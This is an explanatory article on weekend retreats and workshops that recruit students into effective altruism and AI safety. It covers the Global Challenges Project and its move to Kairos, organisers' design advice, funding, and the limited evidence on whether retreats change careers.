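# Weekend retreats that recruit students into AI safety and effective altruism

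## What are these retreats, and who runs them?

Organisers use student retreats to recruit young people into effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The two communities overlap considerably. Since the early 2020s, organisers in both have taken students away for two to five days of talks, one-to-one conversations and career planning. They use the terms "retreat", "workshop" and "summit" more or less interchangeably. The Global Challenges Project (GCP) runs the best-known series. It began as a small team helping university EA groups and is now a programme of Kairos, a nonprofit that brings people into AI safety. Supporters credit these events with starting careers, while critics think they rely on social pressure.

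A Global Challenges Project (GCP) workshop lasts three days, and the students sleep on site. The application takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to GCP's call for its 2025 series, and applicants must be at least 18. GCP tries to pick the people who would gain most at their current stage, and it tells those it rejects not to read much into the decision. Accepted students get reading to do beforehand so that they arrive knowing the basics of AI safety and of biosecurity, which is work against pandemics and the misuse of biology. The workshop consists of overviews of both fields, discussion with other students, conversations with professionals, and career advice.

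*AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, a 2025 listing for Oxford, gives the usual attendance as 20 to 35. A ticket costs $35, including meals and a bed. GCP also helps with travel for some students who could not otherwise come. In 2025 it would consider requests from the Americas for the Boston events, from Europe, Africa and Oceania for Oxford, and from the Americas and Oceania for Berkeley, but it did not list Asia for any of them.

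GCP's stated aim is to help students "determine where they stand" on the two fields, and its call is aimed at three groups. Some already want to work on AI safety or biosecurity and are planning a career around it. Others have read introductory material and don't know what to do next. The least committed think the fields deserve serious thought but haven't decided how much priority to give them. The list leaves out sceptics and people who have never heard of the subject, which matters for any later count of how many attendees end up in the field.

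### The student groups behind the workshops

GCP grew out of EA student groups and uses their vocabulary throughout its workshops. When Emory PreHealth (2022) sent premedical students an advertisement for an eight-week seminar, it described EA as "a research field and social movement" that uses evidence and reason to help others as much as possible with limited resources. The seminar offered weekly readings and discussions on topics such as global health, pandemic preparedness and climate change, as well as a framework for planning a career.

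Students usually start with a reading group, which most student groups call an introductory fellowship. In early 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these groups, put the length of fellowships at 8 to 10 weeks and the average completion rate at about 81%, and participants rated them around 9 out of 10 (CEA, 2021). Stanford EA runs a seven-week version with two hours of reading and one of discussion a week, or 21 hours in total. Students at a residential workshop spend more waking hours than that together by the second evening.

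The groups were growing fast when GCP started. An organiser of Georgia Tech's EA group told the Centre's newsletter, *Funding for EAG/EAGx, more 80k advising, and a student leader summit*, that the group's courses had 8 participants in spring 2021, 35 that autumn and over 120 the following spring. About half of the 120 were in the introductory seminar. The rest were taking a course on AI safety or reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

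The effective altruism movement teaches students about global health and also runs workshops on AI because of cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing the world's problems by how much good a person could do by working on each. One reason to prioritise existential risk is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes a strong form of longtermism in which an action's value depends mainly on how it influences the very long run.

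The same newsletter reported that in early 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda suggested that organisers simplify their pitch and focus on the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century, or biological risks at least a 0.1% chance. If a listener accepts either number, the organiser hardly needs to mention the far future. Emma Abele, one of GCP's founders, made a similar argument on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. She objected to sorting causes into "longtermist" and "neartermist" and wrote that she put AI risk first regardless of her views on longtermism. She complained that people in EA overrate philosophical considerations and underrate empirical ones, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive. So a student at a workshop on AI risk can reject longtermism and still accept the case for working on AI, but that case then rests on the probabilities,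 which are harder for a newcomer to check.

Retreats come after the fellowship, and GCP has never been the only organiser. EA groups at Haverford, Penn, Swarthmore and Bryn Mawr ran a "Next Steps" retreat for students from their fellowships, then put the schedule, COVID protocol and exit survey online for other groups to copy. A retreat doesn't take much money. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, gave the organiser Harry Taussig $8,075 for a retreat for fellows from those four colleges, according to the fund's report *September-December 2021*, by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues.

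### From helping groups to running workshops

The same fund gave GCP's founders their start in April 2021 with two grants, described in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), for work by Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight. Abele had run the EA group at Brown and Aung the one at Oxford, and both groups were reputed to be among the most successful anywhere. The first grant, $84,000, paid Abele and Aung to work full-time for a year and the other two to work half-time. The second, $55,200, covered travel and stipends for about ten student group organisers to live together in Oxford over the summer.

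Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated both grants, supported them mostly because he found Abele and Aung energetic and entrepreneurial. He wanted many projects to compete to provide student groups with visiting speakers, ready-made workshops and events for organisers. He wrote that he would judge a renewal by whether people who run student groups found the team helpful and whether its materials looked good. His criteria didn't include what became of the students. That is reasonable for a team that served organisers, but it means the early funding is little evidence of whether the work changed anyone's career.

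The team first called itself the Student Career Team. The name suits what Abele had noticed while talking to students at Brown, most of them very progressive. They responded better to pitches that led with careers or the long-term future than to "GiveWell style EA", which is built around recommended charities. By the end of 2021 the team had become the Global Challenges Project (GCP) and had received another $174,000 from the fund for contractors on the core team and for salaries and expenses at student groups that GCP managed. Shlegeris thought the Oxford summer had been very valuable. GCP had also taken over EA Books Direct, a service that gives student groups free books to hand out. Daniel and colleagues named Abele, Aung and Sleight as GCP's leaders in a report dated 31 January 2022. Forristal now directs growth at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit whose *Meet the team* page lists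 him as part of GCP's co-founding team.

In 2022 the Global Challenges Project (GCP) was still mainly serving group organisers. In *About the Group Organiser Summit*, it invited them to spend three nights in April at a farm in the British countryside, straight after the movement's London conference, with coaches there and back. The summit was free, and GCP offered to reimburse accepted organisers for their conference costs too, including travel, accommodation and ticket. It was also looking for up to ten interns to spend the summer on community building in Oxford and Berkeley.

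The workshops for ordinary students came out of this period, though it is hard to say exactly when they began. The Global Challenges Project's *Existential Risk Workshop*, an early one, ran for three days in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break. It was advertised to "students interested in effective altruism" who wanted to think seriously about existential risk. It was free, and travel support was available.

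The 2025 series was advertised differently. *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025* (LNE, 2024) announced it on 10 December 2024, five days before applications closed for the first event. GCP planned six workshops, with three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. The title no longer mentioned existential risk, the ticket cost $35, and GCP wanted students with a demonstrated interest in AI safety and biosecurity.

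The events themselves had changed less. The Berkeley event was already about AI and biotechnology, already lasted three days, and already promised meetings with professionals. The 2025 call still offered the company of students who "think seriously about effective altruism" and welcomed applicants who were working through their cause prioritisation. A listing for that October's Boston event, *October Workshop*, included increased engagement with EA among the benefits. GCP had broadened its recruiting to include people who cared about AI and had no particular interest in EA, but it still recruited from the movement.

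The grants show the change of direction more clearly than the advertisements do. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the EA movement, recommended $687,589 for GCP, which Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists as general support awarded in March 2023. The purposes Open Philanthropy names are still the old ones: a summer programme for leaders of EA groups, and a scheme in which experienced members of the community mentor newer ones. Another $441,000 followed in March 2024 for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy describes as following the March 2023 support. Open Philanthropy later added $496,000, again for student workshops, and by then the description no longer mentioned group leaders. GCP had also stopped mentoring people who took ideas from its database of community-building projects, and by June 2023 the database's listing, *Take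 on an Independent EA Community Building Project*, carried a warning that many of the ideas might be out of date.

The three Open Philanthropy grants come to about $1.6 million, of which $937,000 was for workshops. If the last grant paid only for the six workshops planned for 2025, and if each drew 20 to 35 people, the funder spent between $2,400 and $4,100 per student, and the $35 ticket would cover around 1% of that. This is only a rough guess, since Open Philanthropy does not give the period the grant was for.

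Abele left early in this shift. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, she joined METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, as chief of staff in March 2023, the month of the first Open Philanthropy grant, and later became its executive director. She has been on leave since February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member, according to METR's newer profile of her. It is unclear when Aung left, though he was still one of GCP's leaders in the fund's report of January 2022. So although people still associate GCP with both of them, Abele deserves neither credit nor blame for how the 2025 workshops ran, and the same may well be true of Aung.

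### The move to Kairos

In late 2025 Kairos announced that it was taking over GCP. Topaz, writing for Kairos, said GCP's "former leadership" had accepted other opportunities, without naming anyone. The phrase almost certainly doesn't refer to Abele, who had gone to METR more than two years earlier. Kairos said it would pause workshops during the handover, with the next one likely in March or April 2026, and advertised for a director to run the series.

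Kairos already had two programmes that feed into AI safety: SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors remotely, and Pathfinder, which supports university groups. GCP added an in-person programme. Topaz argued that workshops are a good way into the field for people who won't become technical researchers, and that GCP cost about as much per participant as SPAR even though it had to house and feed everyone. Students could also move from a university group to a workshop to a research project within one organisation.

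In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is about thirty times the total of the funder's three earlier grants to GCP, but the money covers all of Kairos's work, and Kairos has not published how much goes to the workshops. Its staff had grown from three in January to twelve, and it planned to have eighteen by the end of the year.

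The workshops also became more frequent. Kairos expected to run six in-person events between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, whereas GCP had planned six for the whole of 2025. Some of the Kairos events may not be GCP workshops in the old sense, since Kairos also runs a series called OASIS for student organisers. Kairos attributes the increase to demand. It was getting more strong applicants than before, many of whom said that recent AI news had drawn them in. SPAR alone had 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, although Kairos admits that more of them are weak.

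Kairos considers short workshops among the most effective ways it knows to get people into the field, and it is building a team to run more kinds of them. It plans events for mid-career professionals, people interested in biosecurity and even narrower audiences. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too much and overestimating how easily it could tell whether each new project was succeeding.

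One of those projects, Talent Commons, is a database that several organisations are piloting to share information about job applicants and people who have taken part in their programmes. Kairos wants it to become the default place to look when filling a job or a programme. It calls the database "consent-first", meaning that people can see everything on their own profile, add to it, or opt out. If the database catches on, the impression a student makes at a three-day workshop could reach employers across the field.

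## How is a retreat designed to change students' plans?

Organisers who favour retreats usually start by criticising classrooms. Trevor Levin, an organiser at Harvard, wrote in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022) that students in classroom-like settings are used to discussing ideas without treating them as a reason to act. They can finish an introductory fellowship, agree with most of it, and still pursue the career they already had in mind. Levin kept meeting people who said this had been true of them until they went on a retreat. He thought a retreat could produce in a day or two a change of direction that might otherwise take months or years.

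Levin stopped endorsing the post as written in August 2023, but it is still a good guide to what organisers were trying to do. When it came out, Miranda Zhang, who had just run a retreat, commented that its advice was close to common knowledge among organisers. A few months earlier, Ashley Lin (2021) had given a similar account in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*. Lin's own fellowship made little impression and may never have finished, because people got busy. Lin thought a summer retreat for high-school students might have prevented a drift away from EA.

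Levin thinks high-achieving students choose careers mainly by identity. He had thought of himself as "a public policy generalist" and looked for useful work that fit. He couldn't consider anything else until it felt safe to give up that label. He came to see himself as someone who tries to do the most good and has provisional ideas about how. If he is right, a student who has always expected to become a lawyer might be swayed more by a weekend with people who dropped similar plans and seem glad they did than by another argument about pandemics.

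The theory depends on the student mostly agreeing already. Levin describes people who know "deep down" that EA is right but are held back by inertia, abstraction or a lack of friends who think the same way. He says a retreat moves them towards values they already want to live by. This description fits someone who has finished a fellowship much better than someone who hasn't yet examined the arguments.

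One commenter, Michael Chen, said that retreats had given him plenty of connections but hadn't made him noticeably more ambitious. He asked whether one-to-one walks around campus would have most of the same effect. Levin thought they would be far less effective because they lack the sustained contact of "a self-contained social world".

Farestvedt (2024) studied 15 retreats as an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism and gave a less dramatic explanation in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*. Attendees most often reported deeper connections with people they already knew slightly. Farestvedt reasoned that acquaintances become friends, friends feel at home in the group, and people who feel at home stay for years or start organising. On this account, a retreat can affect a student without prompting a revelation, and the effect might not show until long afterwards.

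### The rules

Levin's first rule is that less than half of the group should be newcomers, meaning people who have neither finished an introductory syllabus nor read deeply on their own. He now asks for plenty of others who are "pretty knowledgeable about EA", but he seems to have first asked for people already "on board" with it, since an early comment quotes that wording. He wanted a few of them to be at least moderately charismatic and to give EA a major role in their decisions. The original wording fits the theory better, because a knowledgeable sceptic wouldn't show newcomers that changing course is possible.

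Organisers in the American Midwest arrived at a similar mix while planning a retreat for April 2022. According to *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem*, they first meant to invite only promising new members but changed their minds. About 40 people came, half of whom were organisers from other universities or working professionals. The organisers later regretted that they hadn't defined success before they started, or rethought their priorities when they changed the guest list.

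Levin thought students should stay at least one night and preferably two. He thought the best time was a long weekend or the first few weeks of the autumn term, when schedules are still in flux and people are open to new activities. He wanted a lot of time for one-to-one conversations, including on walks, because groups break up into twos and threes as they walk. He also wanted one central room where people would gather when nothing was scheduled, since they would talk about EA anyway if enough of them were already committed to it. He thought natural settings, especially ones with a visible horizon, helped people reflect.

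Students should hear that they can make a difference to global problems if they are ambitious and take the initiative. The organisers of the Pennsylvania retreat for students from four colleges also wanted fellows to feel more ambitious. *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows* lists this goal along with meeting professionals, thinking through career uncertainties and choosing what to do next.

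Levin was less sure about inviting professionals. They show newer people what an EA career looks like and introduce them to others in a field, but they also make an event slower to plan and more nerve-racking to run. He suggested inviting about one for every ten attendees and thought they only needed to stay a few hours. He was equally unsure about having students write or map out their ideas alone.

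Levin was confident that a retreat should include some structured group reflection, and his main example was the Hamming circle. It is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who liked to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a Hamming circle, a few people take turns describing the most important problem they face, while the others ask questions and try to help. Levin recommended doing this after dinner. A student who has been putting off a career decision is quite likely to bring it up, and will then discuss it with people who take the idea of changing plans seriously.

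Global Challenges Project's *Guide to running a retreat/summit* (2022) came out at almost the same time as Levin's post, and he added it to his list of resources. The guide is mostly about logistics. It covers picking a date, finding a venue, applications, the guest list, transport and the programme, and gives a time estimate for each step. These tasks can interfere with the sessions themselves, since, as Levin warned, nobody can lead a session while driving to pick up lunch.

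The Centre for Effective Altruism's September 2024 guide for organisers is more modest than earlier advice about what a retreat needs. It says that much of the value comes from putting people in one place and feeding them. It recommends a cheap, cosy venue with candles over an expensive one, suggests that everyone help with the cooking, and advises organisers to tell attendees what the retreat is meant to achieve.

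### Four days in Maine

Some organisers wanted to replace the fellowship with a retreat. The EA Forum's page on the *Introductory fellowship* lists several such experiments, including an eight-week AI safety course that one group taught in three days. Rachel Weinberg, an organiser at Tufts University, ran another in Maine in October 2022. It included five students new to EA, three students on a more advanced track, four organisers and four professionals, one of whom was Levin. Newcomers made up less than a third of the group.

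Weinberg drew up the programme from a list of ideas that anyone finishing a fellowship must understand and a list of "crazy EA things" that stick in people's heads and make them act, such as the risk of human extinction or the scale of factory farming. Weinberg then added sessions that had worked well at other retreats, cut and combined them, and left time for breaks and walks.

The first day was for settling in. The organisers introduced everyone, explained what the weekend was for and gave advice on getting the most out of it. Some of the group went swimming that night.

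On the second day the newcomers covered nearly all the core material. They began with cognitive biases, spending about ten minutes on each, and the emotional obstacles to doing good. Then, for global health, they read an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord on how much more some treatments achieve per dollar than others. A session on ethics used Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom any passer-by would feel obliged to save. The organisers asked why people apply morality to their relationships and politics but treat a career as a private choice, a question students found particularly moving. For animal welfare, the organisers showed half an hour of *Dominion*, a documentary about farmed animals, which was optional and came with plenty of warnings. The day also covered existential risk and longtermism, and each student estimated the chance of a catastrophe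 this century from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The outline of the AI session was that AI is coming soon, will be a very big deal and could be bad.

That is a lot for one day, and Weinberg had decided against assigning reading in advance because it was already hard to get people to come. Weinberg thought the students absorbed the main points at least as well as they would have in a fellowship, but acknowledged that someone who knows the material might forget how hard it is at first. EA Estonia had more trouble with a similar syllabus in autumn 2025, on a weekend course where everyone went home at night. Most topics ran over time, which cut into the breaks, and participants said they had needed more time to absorb so much new information.

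The third day covered EA as a movement and as a career. Students wrote down their biggest criticisms of EA, whether of a particular idea or of its general feel, and discussed them in pairs of one newer and one more experienced person. Professionals gave talks on biological weapons, AI safety, AI governance and forecasting, and there were also one-to-one conversations and two-minute talks. The day ended with a career workshop, in which the organisers argued that choosing a career is the most important ethical decision of a person's life.

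On the last day, students set goals, learned techniques for sticking to them, and helped each other make plans. They finished with a gratitude circle.

Sessions took up only about half the waking hours. People spent the rest cooking, playing board games, walking to the lighthouse, doing Hamming circles and, on the later nights, dancing on the rocks. Weinberg credited the venue's atmosphere with roughly 10% of the event's success. Sharing bedrooms and sitting around in pyjamas also helped, because people talk more openly when they are less put together. Weinberg felt closer to these students than to any group from an ordinary fellowship.

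Weinberg called the overall effect "manic retreat magic" and contrasted it with fellowships where students debate in a classroom and never notice how much taking the ideas seriously would change their lives. Weinberg also borrowed a term from Duncan Sabien, a writer on workshop design, who says such events make people's minds "muddier", meaning more flexible and open to new ideas.

The order of events followed from Weinberg's belief that people remember the beginning, the climax and the end. The beginning should make a good first impression, and the end should leave people with clear plans and good feelings. The climax is usually the last night, when the mania peaks and people are "most open to new ideas". In Maine, that night fell between the career workshop and the session on making plans.

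Weinberg first offered the event to Tufts students as an "Intro Summit" on the general application form for the group's courses. Of 21 applicants, four were interested and two made it their first choice. About a week and a half before the start, Weinberg renamed it the "Global Priorities Summit", built an attractive web page, signed up professionals and personally invited students who seemed to be careful thinkers or excited about EA. About half of the invited students accepted. Weinberg concluded that prestige and exclusivity bring more sign-ups, and advised other organisers to approach people individually "in a way that makes them feel special".

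Weinberg advised against posters and mailing lists because they brought in few people, a retreat might look extravagant, and a university might not allow a student club to hold one. Weinberg also thought it especially important that people know what they are getting into, because leaving a retreat is harder than dropping out of a fellowship. Someone who decides on the second day in Maine that EA isn't for them has to stay and have a bad time.

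### A lighter weekend at Harvard

The retreat Levin gave as an example in the comments on his post needed far less preparation. About 32 people from Harvard's EA group went to a retreat centre in spring 2022, and the organisers planned the programme in around two hours because they already had workshops ready. The group arrived on Friday evening and played board games. Saturday began with an opening session and hikes. The afternoon had three slots for workshops on subjects such as AI policy and forecasting, and students could go for a one-to-one walk instead in any slot. The evening included dinner, followed by Hamming circles, a hot tub and a fire pit. Sunday had more walks, a career reflection session and a closing session.

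A student could have spent all Saturday afternoon walking and talking without hearing an argument from an organiser. Levin didn't try to bring in professionals, because the group already had many enthusiastic members and he thought casual time together was probably very valuable. Weinberg needed the sessions to teach newcomers. Both retreats still ended with time on careers and a closing round.

### Student AI safety workshops now

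The organisers of recent AI safety workshops have kept much of this structure, but they give less time to the general case for EA and far more to people who work in the field. In *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, a short recommendation to fellow students at Williams College, Smith recalls four experts at a January workshop who presented their research and then "hung around for hours to chat". Topaz wanted GCP's next director to know enough about AI safety and biosecurity to answer questions from sharp participants. Topaz also described the workshops both as a place to think critically and as a way to motivate talented people to contribute.

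*Workshop Schedule*, an unsigned timetable for a three-night event, includes three hours of talks, three hours of small-group discussion with guests and three and a half hours of one-to-one conversations. It also includes a group walk, an hour and a quarter for "reflections" and, on the last night, 90 minutes of Hamming circles. It has no session on criticisms, though anyone could raise them in the discussions. The timetable uses Coefficient Giving's new name, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest, and the event may have been for group organisers rather than ordinary students.

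The small-group sessions had 15 places for guests, while Levin's rule of thumb would have called for three guests at a workshop of 30 people. Several guests came from organisations that give out money. Three of the five in the last small-group session were from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Kairos. As well as picturing a career in AI safety, participants at such an event can meet people who might fund it.

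Not every short course has moved this way. EA Finland's *Organizing EA Crash Courses* describes weekend courses in 2025 that were meant to make people curious about EA in general, with six one-hour workshops and a short film about AI risk. The organisers said they would rather run the weekly programme, partly because they thought small reading groups allowed deeper relationships. Weinberg found the opposite, though Weinberg's students were sharing a house.

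Longer courses can teach technical skills that a weekend can't. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of a ten-day AI safety bootcamp in Germany in 2024, describes a programme that was about half technical, with exercises such as building the language model GPT-2 from scratch. Yet what surprised the participant most was the value of focused self-reflection "in a motivating atmosphere", and then the friendships. The participant also wanted more technical content, and doubted that anyone could become even remotely competent in ten days.

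The student groups at Harvard and MIT have also run joint workshops. AISST, the Harvard group, uses them to bring together members, students from its introductory course and researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Are we cooked?* is a Carnegie Mellon student's diary of the workshop in late March 2026. On the first evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the probability of AI killing a billion people or more under various scenarios, much as Weinberg's students had done for catastrophes in general. The next day consisted of talks, small groups and one-to-ones, and only one speaker came from academia. The student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. to 5 a.m. thinking or talking to people, and blamed this for catching a cold afterwards.

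The student arrived planning to become an academic, suspicious of AI companies and convinced that the world wouldn't end in five years. By the first night, the student had written in the diary that "maybe working at OpenAI isn't inherently wrong", as long as one has good intentions. Over the weekend, many people argued that AI might automate research within two or three years, which would leave little time for a doctorate. When the student objected that AI can't replace "true knowledge", someone pointed to the phrase, and the student later wondered whether it was just a way of coping. But not everyone pushed the student in the same direction. The academic David Bau advised starting a PhD only with something one needs to teach others, and many of the researchers shared the student's wish for strict regulation.

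After taking the bus back to MIT, the student sat on campus for a while, tried to work in the library and couldn't. The student felt "alone" for the next couple of days, and others who had been to such workshops reported the same feeling. On the plane home, the student still planned to go to graduate school but was less sure it would have enough impact.

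## Do retreats bring people into AI safety work?

Many people who went on student retreats now work in AI safety. Some of them would have done so anyway, so counting them doesn't show how many people the retreats brought into the field. A retreat's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its students went on to do and what they would have done without it. Organisers can find out what the students did, but they have to guess at the alternative.

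It's hard to guess what these students would have done without a retreat because they aren't typical. The selection effect, meaning the difference in outcomes that comes from who attends rather than what the event does, could be large. Global Challenges Project's (GCP) *Advice for Applying to Our Workshops* recommends introductory reading before students apply. GCP also looked for "high-potential students" through EA university groups, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's job listing *Events Associate*. Under Kairos, the director then interviews candidates and chooses among them, according to Kairos' *Director of Global Challenges Project*. Each step makes it more likely that attendees were already heading into the field.

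An extreme case is a weekend retreat that UCLA's EA group held about when powerful AI will arrive. Most of the 12 participants were already planning careers in AI safety. They liked the event a lot, but even if all 12 went on to work in the field, the retreat might have made no difference to their choice of career.

In 2018, a commenter on an early retreat review took this worry further, arguing that people who are enthusiastic about EA will contribute anyway and that people who aren't will rarely become so over a weekend. Someone else replied that they basically forgot about EA when away from the community and did much more after spending time with it. A retreat might therefore matter even if it converts nobody, by speeding up people's involvement or keeping them from drifting away. A good measure of a retreat's impact would have to include these effects.

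### Testimony

Some people in the field mention short events when they describe how they got there. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) asked several people how they came to their jobs and what had mattered most. Max Nadeau had thought since high school that human-level AI was coming, but didn't know anyone was working on the problem until college. He credits Impact Generator, a small workshop series in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, with "a major acceleration to my career". He planned to be in the area for three days but stayed six weeks, because someone he met there offered him a teaching post at a bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He then did an internship, and after that got a job at Coefficient Giving.

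Adam Kaufman thinks he probably got his current job at Redwood through a hot tub conversation with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups. Ryan Kidd directs MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. He ranks Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, third among his influences, behind his university EA group and *The Precipice*. Icecone also changed Levin's plans from "probably will work in biosecurity" to probably working on AI policy or building the EA community. He now works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving.

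These accounts are more convincing than praise on a feedback form because they include the people met and the jobs offered. But they mostly describe retreats speeding up a path that people were already on. Kidd, for example, had co-organised an EA group and finished a course on AI safety before Icecone. Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Kaufman calls his Harvard group "fairly counterfactual" and says that interning at Redwood was necessary too. These claims can all be true, but if the group, the retreat and the internship programme each count Kaufman as a success, the same career is counted three times.

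Bergal admits to cherry-picking the stories, and works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of programme. Even among these favourable stories, nobody credits GCP, Abele or Aung. This is only weak evidence against GCP, because many of those quoted got involved in 2022 or earlier, when GCP still mainly served group organisers.

### Levin's guess

We can't learn from testimony how often a retreat has such an effect. When Michael Chen asked for a number, Levin estimated, "not with much confidence", that the median attendee gets slightly more into EA and that 5–10% have a major shift in priorities. His example of a major shift was someone who goes from seeing EA as a cool way to think about climate policy to being seriously alarmed about existential risk.

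Fifty people registered for the Harvard retreat and about 32 came, so his guess implies two or three major shifts. If the guess is right, that is a very good result for about 10 to 12 hours of preparation, most of it spent on the venue and on messages to attendees. The guess is nearly impossible to check from a single weekend, because an organiser would learn little from seeing either no shifts or three. With 32 attendees, a true rate of 10% would produce no shifts about 3% of the time, and a true rate of 5% would do so about 19% of the time.

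Levin was also describing a change in people's priorities, not their jobs, and some of them will never act on it. He later withdrew his endorsement of the post, partly because retreats took more time than he had realised. He had spent about 35 hours running a policy retreat in Washington, and he came to think that events should serve a specific audience, such as early-career people who want to meet the city's AI policy professionals.

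### Asking people before and after

Organisers can get slightly better evidence by surveying the same people twice. *Review of CZEA "Intense EA Weekend" retreat* (Kulveit, 2018) covers 25 people who spent a weekend with the Czech EA association, half of whom were already active in it. The average number of EAs they knew well enough to describe in three sentences rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Their self-rated knowledge of EA rose from 5.1 to 6.5 out of 10, and the time they planned to spend on EA rose from 11.8 to 13.8 hours a week.

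The retreat cost about €75 per person and took 200 hours of organisers' time. Two extra hours a week from 25 people is 50 hours, so if everyone had done as they planned, their extra work would have matched the organisers' hours in a month. It's doubtful that everyone did, because people filled in the form at the end of the retreat, when enthusiasm is highest. Kulveit planned another survey after six months and already suspected that some newly motivated people had lost interest because the organisers had nothing ready for them to do.

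*AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) reports the results of a follow-up survey for a three-day retreat in Berlin. The retreat brought together 67 people, about half of them students, who all either worked on AI safety already or intended to. Four months later, 36 of them answered the survey. Seven said the retreat had influenced which area they worked in. One of the seven had quit a job to move into AI safety, and another had decided not to switch topics after all. Five people had applied to MATS because of the retreat, and two got into its in-person programme.

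Nine people said at the end of the retreat that they would start projects. Wache expected about five of them to do it, but encouragingly, more than nine people did. Wache also left out anything that people said they would have done anyway, which most organisers don't do. But people are not very good judges of that, and the 31 who didn't reply probably got less out of the weekend. If none of those 31 changed anything, the seven are about 10% of attendees, and the one clear move into the field is 1.5%. Most of the others had already made that move or decided to, so the figure for uncommitted students could be higher or lower.

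### Retreats against fellowships

An organiser can't tell from this evidence whether to run a retreat or another reading group. The closest thing to a comparison is Weinberg's four-day retreat in Maine. Its eight students gave feedback similar to what students give an ordinary introductory fellowship. This surprised Weinberg, because they had seemed more excited than any fellowship group she had seen.

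Their later involvement looked better. Two joined the advanced fellowship immediately, one signed up for a more advanced retreat, and one more came to the group's events. That makes at least four out of eight, whereas Weinberg estimates that only 2–10% of people who start an introductory fellowship go on to engage with EA.

The gap is large, but the attendees were heavily selected, which Weinberg herself says makes the numbers confusing. She had recruited largely by personal invitation, and three of the eight were already on the advanced track. She also wrote within weeks of the event, and turning up to something a few weeks later takes little commitment. In the retreat's favour, about two in ten of her closest friends in EA said they would never have signed up for or finished a fellowship. If that is common, a retreat reaches some people whom a fellowship would lose.

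The retreat cost about $9,000, or $1,125 per fellow. A fellowship for 12 to 14 students costs about $1,800, or $130 to $150 per student, mostly for books and food. Weinberg thought she could have hosted 12 to 14 people in Maine for $11,000, which would have lowered the cost to between $800 and $900 per person.

The retreat also took more time. For 12 places, Weinberg counted 230 hours: 30 of preparation, 60 from visiting professionals and 140 from organisers at the event. The same number of fellowship places takes about 92 hours, with 20 spent on administration and 72 on leading discussions. The ratio is 2.5, which Weinberg adjusts to 1.7 because the organisers also benefited from the weekend and the professionals might have met the students at some other event. The adjustment is reasonable but rough. Both ratios also assume that all 12 retreat places were filled. With the eight fellows who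 came, the unadjusted ratio per person is about 3.7.

If 2–10% of participants stay involved, a fellowship costs roughly $1,300 to $7,500 per engaged student. The Maine retreat cost $2,250 per engaged student. A retreat could therefore cost much more per student than a fellowship but no more per engaged student, provided that the weekend caused the engagement. If the four students would have stayed involved after a fellowship as well, Weinberg paid about eight times as much per student for the same result.

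### What Kairos claims

Kairos has far more participants to learn from than any student group, and it is confident in its workshops. When Kairos took over GCP in late 2025, Topaz claimed that GCP's workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that their impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. A SPAR project takes three months of part-time work (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *SPAR Spring 2026*), so it would be impressive if a three-day workshop had nearly as much impact. But "within an order of magnitude" means anything from a tenth of SPAR's impact to ten times as much. Given equal costs, the claim could be true whether GCP is a bargain or a waste of money.

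Kairos also wrote in its advertisement for a director that GCP had been "quite impactful" in motivating students, based on data it had seen. It didn't include the data, and it is easier for a workshop to motivate students than to get them into AI safety work.

By 2026 Kairos was calling short workshops the best intervention it knew for getting people who had already encountered AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work". It had also identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent looked up past participants, then staff checked each one by hand and counted only jobs at organisations that met a fairly high bar. This is a better method than asking for success stories, and Kairos may well be right that the count is conservative.

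However, the count isn't evidence about workshops, because it covers every programme Kairos has run, and Kairos only took over GCP's workshops that year. Most of the 80 must have come through SPAR or Pathfinder. Kairos also didn't say how many participants it had checked, so we can't calculate a rate for comparison. It argues that a large fraction of the 80 owe their move mainly to Kairos, since many had been through no other organisation's programmes. But the field is growing, and they might well have found another way in.

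The effect of retreats is getting harder to measure because more people are coming to AI safety by themselves. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants do useful work within 5 to 9 months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years, and it attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency. Some participants are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. A workshop in 2026 will therefore have more alumni in the field a year later than one in 2022, even if it has no effect on their decisions. If a workshop does cause someone to leave a degree, its benefit is the value of the new work minus the value of what that person gave up.

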